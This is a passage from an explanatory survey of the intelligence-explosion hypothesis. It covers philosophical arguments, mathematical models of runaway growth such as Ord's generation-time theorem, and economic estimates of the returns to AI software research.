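The main philosophical reply is *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), in which Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. For the strong version, they rely on evidence about progress in machine learning and on a mathematical model.

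Their model assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles research labour. A critic objected that a second copy of an AI is not like a second researcher, because it has the same ideas and the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can duplicate. The copies could retrain and specialise, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring humans must accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted this for a few Avas, but thought a whole company of them would be prone to groupthink. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the assumption was not true by definition, but was confident it was roughly right.

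The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but says it is credible that AI systems could improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments count most strongly against the extreme scenarios. They are also almost entirely about the conditions for sustaining an explosion, so someone could accept all of them and still think a laboratory could set off a large burst of progress.

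### The premise that turns a possibility into a method

Chalmers's argument requires that some class of systems exists whose members can always build better members of the same class, and that people can build the first member. Both could be true without anyone knowing which class it is. Similarly, Szilard was right that some element would sustain a chain reaction before he knew which one.

Even if a way to start an intelligence explosion exists, showing that starting one is feasible takes an extra premise. Some actor must know a particular method and have the resources to use it, and the method's products must improve on it by enough in each round to keep the process going.

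Philosophical argument cannot establish the first half of that premise, because proving that a method exists doesn't identify it. In 2010 Chalmers could only list approaches that might work, and he added that every approach so far had proved surprisingly difficult. Decades of engineering have now produced a definite candidate, which is to hand more and more machine-learning research to AI systems.

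Argument alone also can't establish that the returns are large enough. Suppose there are two worlds where people build human-level AI by an extendible method and every machine designs a better one. In the first, each generation improves on the last by 10%. In the second, the first gain is also 10%, but the gains then halve each time, so the machines never get more than about 21% above where they started. Good's reasoning applies equally to both worlds, so we can't use it to work out which one we live in. The sceptic has the same difficulty, because good ideas could be getting harder to find in either world. The worlds differ in how quickly that difficulty rises compared with the ability to deal with it, which has to be measured.

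Measurement also has limits, because high returns today do not guarantee high returns fifty rounds later, as Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example shows. But someone who wants to start the process needs only a fair chance of success, not a guarantee for every round. Evidence from the first few rounds would change the odds considerably.

To use such evidence, Yudkowsky has proposed that each side write down its view as a set of growth curves linking effort invested to ability gained, say which past events each curve should explain, and discard the curves that history contradicts. He expected this to yield a few rough yes-or-no answers at best. He also believed that history already rules out most of the regular curves that do not lead to an explosion. Thorstad, however, thinks the history of computer hardware is evidence against an explosion.

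## Mathematical models of when improvement runs away

Most of the growth curves that people have proposed for an intelligence explosion come from a single equation. If A is some measure of how capable AI is, then

rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here k sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p is the feedback strength described earlier. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate of improvement.

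The processes in this table all start at A = 1 with an improvement rate of 0.1 a month, so they look the same at first.

| p | Kind of growth | A after 50 months | A after 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 1,024 | Infinite |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite since month 10 | Infinite since month 10 |

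When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. If p is 2, the first doubling takes 5 months, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 months. This is a mathematical singularity, and it occurs after 1/(k × (p − 1)) months if the process starts at A = 1.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that any process growing at least this fast, with p above 1, reaches infinity no later than that date. If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, it never does. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough. He then showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent above 1 is enough, though the date gets later as the exponent approaches 1. With an exponent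 of 1.01, the process in the table would take 83 years.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. Some growth theorists therefore reject exponents above 1. They also reject exponents below 1, because these imply that knowledge began from nothing at some past date. That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replied that a simplified model need not hold for all time. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists still use them away from those points. An equation that fitted AI progress while A rose a millionfold would be a very good one even if it failed after that.

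### Computers that speed up computers

Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, is the case where p is 2. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out his original, more detailed model, which assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years while the computer science community stays at its human size. If AI systems make that community effectively twice as large, the doubling time falls to two years. Money then determines how quickly the artificial part of the community grows.

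He supposed that machines equal to the whole human community would one day cost 100 million dollars, which he expected around 2025. If 10 million dollars a year were spent from then on, the machines' capability would become infinite in about 11 years. It would take 4.6 years with ten times the budget and 21.5 years with a tenth of it.

Solving his equation for the middle case shows that most of the growth comes late. The community takes about five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, and all growth beyond a hundredfold happens in the last six weeks. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

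His critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that they would find more. The schedule is an even bigger problem. In the version where the first doubling takes two years, the tenth would have to take a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes, including the time to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. Each generation has also needed more researchers and more capital than the last.

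In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how far such a model could be weakened before it no longer produced a singularity. He began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. He then decided this was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computing.

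Moravec then weakened the assumed link between knowledge and computing speed. The model still produced a singularity after several such changes, until he made speed proportional to knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth. The singularity returned if computing power grew with the square of knowledge, as it could if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. He had expected no singularity between these two cases.

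### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The power-law equation makes it look as though growth must either be exponential or slower, or else hit infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, allows the rate of improvement to be any function f(A) of present capability. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of improvement, so the time needed to climb all the way from the starting level A₀ is

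time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero as A grows. If f(A) falls to zero, progress stops at that value of A.

Adding up the time A takes for each doubling makes the condition easier to see. When f(A) is A, every doubling takes equally long, so the total is infinite. When f(A) is A², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite. When f(A) is A × log(A), the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time.

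A still grows very fast, because its exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Squaring the logarithm makes the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, and the singularity returns. Moravec had noticed in 2003 that multiplying by further logarithms of logarithms gives triple and quadruple exponentials, which come ever closer to a singularity without having one.

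The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred A × log(A) as a description of the real world. In Kurzweil (2005), *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he argued that a network of n users is worth about n × log(n), because the benefit to each user grows with the logarithm of the network's size. He also thought that historical data on computing fitted a double exponential, and he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The last reason is weak, because a double exponential would also soon use up any finite supply.

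Kurzweil also reached a double exponential by assuming that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially, regardless of how fast knowledge grows. Sandberg questioned this assumption because more knowledge should also speed up growth in the economy that pays for those resources. With any such feedback, the model behaves much like the power law with an exponent above 1. Solomonoff had expected similarly strong returns, as he thought doubling a machine's capacity would much more than double its scientific output. His reason was that the machine's parts could share all their knowledge, whereas human scientists have to talk to each other.

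Ord finds A × log(A) plausible if A counts AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their total number. He thinks growth between exponential and singular matters because improvement comes in rounds. If improvement were smooth, he would consider such growth little more than an interesting footnote, since slight duplication of effort could push a process out of that narrow range.

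### Generation time

Suppose a laboratory uses each model to help design the next one, and gets no benefit from the new model until it is ready. If each round adds A² to the capability A, a starting value of 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous version of this process, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after half a unit of time, but the version with rounds stays finite after any finite number of rounds.

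A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds before some date, which depends on the generation time, the time that one trip round the feedback loop takes. If every round takes at least a month, or at least a second, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, however much each one achieves. Ord turns this into a theorem. There is a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total
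- the gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total

The proof has three cases. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds, just as the gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20 points. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, all the rounds finish by a definite date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

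Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A becomes a number with 620 digits after four rounds, which take about two units of time. But the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In his other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 101 units, although one unit earlier it has gained only about 461.

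So whether a process has a singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic or dangerous it would be. The first process would transform the world almost at once, while the second would look unremarkable until very close to the end.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which improvements arrive at random, and more often as capability rises. The randomness produces a wide range of possible dates for the singularity but leaves the threshold at p = 1. Adding a fixed delay, however short, before each improvement starts to help with research removes the singularity. In the version without randomness, growth then becomes doubly exponential in the long run.

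Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If every round takes a year but the first multiplies A by 2, the next by 4 and the third by 16, the doubling time falls from a year to six months to three months and keeps heading towards zero. But the generation time stays at a year, so no singularity occurs.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops already take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software tools around it. But this changes only a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and the improvements probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. AI could shorten the loop that includes training runs by making those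 runs faster, but Ord expects this to reach a limit too.

A literal singularity therefore looks extremely hard to start, because it would need an improvement loop whose duration shrinks toward zero. An intelligence explosion in the looser sense does not need this, since capability can rise faster and faster over many rounds even if each round takes at least a month.

### Measures that can reach infinity

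All these models treat A as a number, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intelligence. Economic models of AI research often let A stand for computational efficiency, which can be measured. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because it produces more and more AI workers of the same ability. He regards it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

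As with chess ratings, changing the scale can make exponential growth look like a straight line. It has less effect on whether A reaches infinity, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Whether there is a singularity is therefore the same on many different scales, even when the change of scale affects whether growth is faster than exponential.

This no longer holds when one of the measures has a maximum. Suppose an AI system repeats one kind of task. At 90% reliability it fails once in 10 tasks on average, at 99% once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. A graph of that average could reach infinity on a particular day, while a graph of reliability reached 100%. Reaching infinity in this way would require nothing impossible, and the system could still be bad at other tasks.

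Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a popular measure of progress, behaves somewhat like this. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests perfectly at any length, but it might still learn less efficiently than a person or lack creativity.

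Efficiency has a similar gap. With unlimited computing power, AI systems could solve many problems they can't solve now. But much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it isn't clear that more computing power would help as much on other tasks.

Depending on what A measures, it can reach infinity without unlimited intelligence. This is a reason to be careful about which graph to extrapolate, but it hardly makes a singularity easier to start, because perfect reliability would not by itself reduce the length of a research cycle to zero.

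### From acceleration to a plateau

Real processes also reach limits. Intelligence itself may have a maximum, and the energy of one star can support only so much of it. Many limits may be much lower. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Flaws in the first AI in the series may also stop improvement early, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels.

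Ord expects AI progress to reach the limit on generation time before the limit on capability. In the scenario he finds plausible, AI capability at first grows exponentially at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a speed set by machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

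As an example with invented numbers, suppose every round of improvement doubles capability. The first round takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, capability would become infinite at month 120. But suppose no round can take less than a month. The process reaches that limit after 24 rounds, or about 110 months, with capability at about 17 million times its starting level. From then on, capability doubles once a month. At month 120, when it would be infinite without the limit, it is about 8.6 billion times its starting level.

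The simple model is almost exactly right for the first nine years but wrong about the end. Those nine years are more useful for judging whether a laboratory could set off an enormous acceleration than the fact that capability never becomes infinite. The answer also depends on how short rounds of improvement can become and how high capability can rise. If rounds could not get shorter than six months, or capability could not exceed ten times its present level, very little would deserve to be called an explosion.

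### What early growth can reveal

Growth can keep accelerating without leading to a singularity, although under the power-law equation accelerating growth means that p is above 1 and a singularity is coming. Suppose that capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points every month. Capability is then about 310 times its starting level after a year and 81 million times after two. The smooth version of this curve is e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, and it is finite at every date.

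Calculating the growth exponent from each pair of months would give about 8.3, then 3.2, then 2.1, and the result would keep falling towards 1 without ever reaching it. An exponent that is always above 1 is therefore not enough for a singularity. The condition depends on the whole curve, including the part still in the future. An exponent below 1 today doesn't rule out a singularity either, because a better source of improvement could appear next year and take the process to infinity.

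Jafari and colleagues propose that companies track how quickly improvement rises with capability and use the slope to certify that a runaway is impossible. Their theorem is correct if the exponent stays at or below 1 permanently, but measurements from the past year can't establish that it will. The measurements could still serve as a warning, alongside the limits on power and computing they also propose.

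Even when the form of the equation is known, telling acceleration from steady growth takes time. Li and colleagues illustrate their model with an exponent of 1.39 and capability that at first doubles about every four and a half months. Capability in the smooth equation then reaches infinity in under 17 months. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, their formula implies that an ideal observer needs about 29 improvements to tell the two kinds of growth apart with a 5% error rate. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows exactly what both kinds of growth would look like. The 29 improvements would take about 11 months, roughly two thirds of the time before capability becomes infinite. Real observers see only papers, product releases and benchmark scores, so they would probably need longer.

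Knowing that the exponent is above 1 isn't enough to date the singularity either. If the exponent is only just above 1, the singularity could be extremely far away, as in the 83-year case. Li and colleagues show that uncertainty about how close the exponent is to 1 can make the average waiting time infinite, even when a singularity is certain to come eventually. They say their figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

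Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against. But he calls this evidence limited, especially near the threshold, where small measurement errors completely change the long-run result. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling and how far generation times could shrink. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

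Ord went further than his theorem in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, with the stress on "probably". The theorem alone doesn't support that judgement, because it rules out infinitely fast improvement but allows almost any finite rate. For someone deciding whether to try to start an explosion, the useful numbers are the returns over the next few rounds of self-improvement and the length of each round.

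## Economic models fitted to data on AI progress

To estimate the returns on self-improvement, economists treat AI research as an industry that turns effort into ideas. Most of them start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how whole economies produce new technology. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

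Here A is the level of AI software, R is the research effort devoted to improving it, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, which slows research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.7, they are only about 1.6 times as fast because some of them do the same work. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which also slows research. If β is 0.5, a team of constant size sees its percentage growth rate fall to a tenth by the time the software is a hundred times better.

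A fixed team of humans therefore can't produce an explosion if β is above zero. As with the chips in Thorstad's example, research effort has to keep growing to sustain a steady percentage rate of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found the same pattern in other industries, including agriculture.

### When the researchers are software

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of the software is then

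growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)

This rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to software research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. (The growth exponent p from the mathematical models equals 1 + λ − β here, so it passes 1 exactly when r does.)

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, so the AI workforce more than doubles too, which is more than enough to double the effort again.

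Suppose no effort is duplicated, so that λ is 1. If r is 1.2, β is about 0.83 and each doubling of efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, three doublings take 32 months with the higher r and 43 months with the lower one, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about 6 years with the higher r and almost 25 with the lower.

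The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, so a laboratory could cross the threshold and notice little change for years.

The model describes a company that tries to start an intelligence explosion with the chips it already owns, so r is a fairly direct measure of whether the process could sustain itself for a real company. But the model assumes that the main starting condition, AI that can do all the research, has already been met.

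### Published estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly. But if software improves at a steady percentage rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, and r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report on software intelligence explosions, made such a comparison across several kinds of software. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later made an estimate from computer vision (image recognition). Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, which has a long record of programs and ratings. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), produced figures for language models and vision. Tadepalli collected these estimates and added his own.

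| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

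Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to present AI and the most favourable to an explosion. The least favourable estimate is for chess, which is also the furthest from modern AI research.

Estimates of r depend heavily on what counts as research effort. The staff of frontier laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If effort also includes the chips that researchers use for experiments, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing the same software progress by this faster growth lowers r by a quarter, which takes Tadepalli's central value from 1.07 to 0.80. How well researchers could manage without more chips for experiments is a separate dispute.

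All these estimates also come from a period when humans did nearly all the research. Using them to predict an explosion assumes that adding AI researchers has the same effect as hiring more people.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the simple model, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli notes that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of AI progress that the simple model combines.

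In Tadepalli's model, efficiency is the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If an AI starts writing better code with the same amount of computing, this counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it with less computing.

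How much each kind of progress matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to human labour and laboratories respond by using about 6% more of it per human researcher, σ is about 0.6. If they can't change the mix at all, σ is 0, as with car bodies and steering wheels. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, no matter how plentiful the other becomes.

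Tadepalli applies σ to the tasks that make up AI research and sets it at 0.61. He borrowed this value from a model of the whole economy, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

With that value, efficiency alone can't produce an explosion. If AI can do half of all research tasks, even infinitely cheap AI labour raises research output by a factor of 5.9 at most, because people still have to do the other half. The ceiling is about 370 if AI can do 90% of tasks and about 134,000 if it can do 99%. The general formula is

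ceiling = (1 ÷ share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ were 0, the ceiling with 90% of tasks would be only 10, as in Thorstad's example of a process whose last tenth can't speed up.

Greater capability alone would not start an intelligence explosion either. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI labour equivalent to another 1,000. Even if the AI learned to do every task, the laboratory would still have the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers, because greater capability spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Only greater efficiency adds workers, much as population growth does in models of the human economy.

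An explosion in this model therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and the slower one sets the long-run pace. Tadepalli defines a version of r for each, and both must be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort.

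Earlier work seemed to require complete automation. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which growth runs away only if invention is fully automated, and stays steady if people keep a sufficiently important part of the work. In Tadepalli's model people always keep some part, but an explosion can still happen because that part can shrink towards zero quickly enough that the limit it imposes keeps rising.

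This makes the question easier to study, because researchers can watch the human share shrink now, before full automation. As Tadepalli says, it also makes the model a poor guide to what would happen afterwards. The model also has no generation time, so any sustained acceleration in it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's theorem is a good reason to discount that part of the result.

### Using time horizons to estimate the automated share

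Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons as a substitute. He assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. If he also knows how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths, he can calculate what share of the work is automated at a given time horizon.

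He estimates how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths from 96 METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions. He assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so the share of work in tasks longer than T hours falls in proportion to T^(−k). His estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If people still had to do half of all work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second to 8%.

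The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which are not available in an explosion with fixed chips, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of it to software. His inputs, with the yearly growth rates converted into multiples, are these:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
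| Growth in research effort | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Growth in time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| k, the spread of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

With growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where 2.5-fold is 0.92 and 2.4-fold is 0.86, the two returns are

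efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ effort growth = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (k × software share × horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × effort growth) = 3.45

The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. At the central values, doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 the loop needs. The same doubling raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about elevenfold. So efficiency is probably the bottleneck, and lowering its returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

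The estimate of capability returns is well above the threshold but poorly supported. Tadepalli starts fitting the curve at four hours, but only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than that, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. Starting at one hour instead lowers k to 0.52 and capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has almost the same effect. Either change alone leaves capability returns above the threshold, but together they lower them to about 0.5.

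METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, pointed out in September 2026 that on OpenAI's own research tasks, its models had a time horizon of only about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Benchmarks would have suggested several hours. But Tadepalli's formula uses the horizon's growth rate, not its length, so a horizon that is sixteen times too long gives the same answer if it doubles at the right speed.

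However, the same data also raise a doubt about growth. OpenAI's result for July was similar to its average for the first seven months of the year, but it should have been about 60% above that average if the horizon on these tasks had been doubling every 131 days. Seven months is a short period, and researchers may give harder work to better models. But if progress on real research is this much slower than on benchmarks, capability returns could be well below 3.45.

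### The 49% of simulations that explode

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of values drawn from his ranges. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of them and capability returns in 85%. Both were above 1 in 49%, so an explosion happened in those simulations. In 37%, only capability returns were above 1. In 7%, only efficiency returns were, and in the remaining 7%, neither was.

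Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it is only the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. A probability would also have to account for the chance that the model is wrong. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and it includes AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency. Such AI could make an explosion more likely than the model implies.

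His estimate of efficiency growth shows how much the 49% depends on judgement. It is a weighted average of four published figures:

- the falling cost of running openly available language models at a fixed score on science questions, 3.2-fold a year (half of the weight)
- the falling training compute for language models, 2.7-fold a year (a sixth)
- the same for image recognition, 2.5-fold a year (a sixth)
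- the part of the gains in training that does not depend on the size of the model, 1.1-fold a year (a sixth)

Each taken alone, these estimates would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1. If Tadepalli had relied entirely on running costs and kept the same spread, efficiency returns would have been above 1 in about 76% of simulations, instead of 56%. If he had given half the weight to the lowest estimate and a sixth to each of the others, the figure would have been about 16%. His choice is reasonable because running costs determine how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support, but other reasonable choices could give a very different percentage.

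The lowest estimate raises the possibility that algorithms improved mainly by making better use of larger and larger training runs. Such gains could not be relied on in an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer an explanation more favorable to an explosion, which is that researchers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different algorithms.

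Tadepalli's firmer result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. He also calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The rate of efficiency growth would therefore be the most useful input for researchers to measure, even if nobody should take the 49% literally.

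### How much each improvement would have to help

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a more capable model would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself, and compare this with what AI users report. They don't model which research tasks AI can do.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It then follows its basic model's feedback loop one link at a time. It takes both research effort and software efficiency to be tripling each year, so doubling effort doubles efficiency (a return of 1). Data on past models imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. To close the loop, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must add about 15%.

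They estimate that each point has actually added about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model the company released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only one input to research, so speeding it up fourfold would speed up research by less.

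On these numbers, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. But the 9% is an average over more than a year. In the extreme case where the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

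The threshold is uncertain too. Whitfill and Cunningham cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of building a model is included. If that is right and research effort is still only tripling each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. In their note on the paper, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

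Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues show how growth could speed up and then fade if AI helps with some parts of the work but not others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing the computing used by that process to zero would make training twice as efficient, but progress would then stop until AI could improve the other. Alternatively, the loop could run on narrow skills alone (the weak correlation in Chalmers's list of obstacles), so that software accelerates without much effect on the rest of the economy.

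Revenue could strengthen the loop. If better models earn more, a company can buy more chips and data to improve the next models. In an extended version of the model, the strengths of the software loop and the loops that run through revenue add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would not sustain itself alone, but it would if economic loops added 0.5. This route would probably be slower because building chips takes time, but a company that can't start an explosion from software alone might still start one this way.

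### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), he described this figure as a tentative calibration. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, and concedes that he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated it.

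Naam and Tadepalli differ partly because they describe different times. Naam's figure describes the loop as it is now, while Tadepalli's returns describe where the process is heading as AI takes over nearly all research tasks. Suppose AI labour currently accounts for 15% of a laboratory's research spending. By a standard rule in economics, a 1% increase in AI labour then adds about 0.15% to research effort. Even with Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07, the loop's present strength would be only 0.16, or about six times too weak. The 15% is an invented number, because laboratories publish almost nothing about this share, but the example shows that both men could be right.

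Different estimates of the present productivity gain can explain a similar gap between Naam and Cunningham and colleagues. Naam cites OpenAI data showing that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If 1.6 replaces the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each ECI point adds about 3% instead of 9%, and the loop is five times too weak. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures cover different models and a different period. But the number of experiments is arguably a better measure of productivity than engineers' own impressions, though it would miss any improvement in the quality of the experiments.

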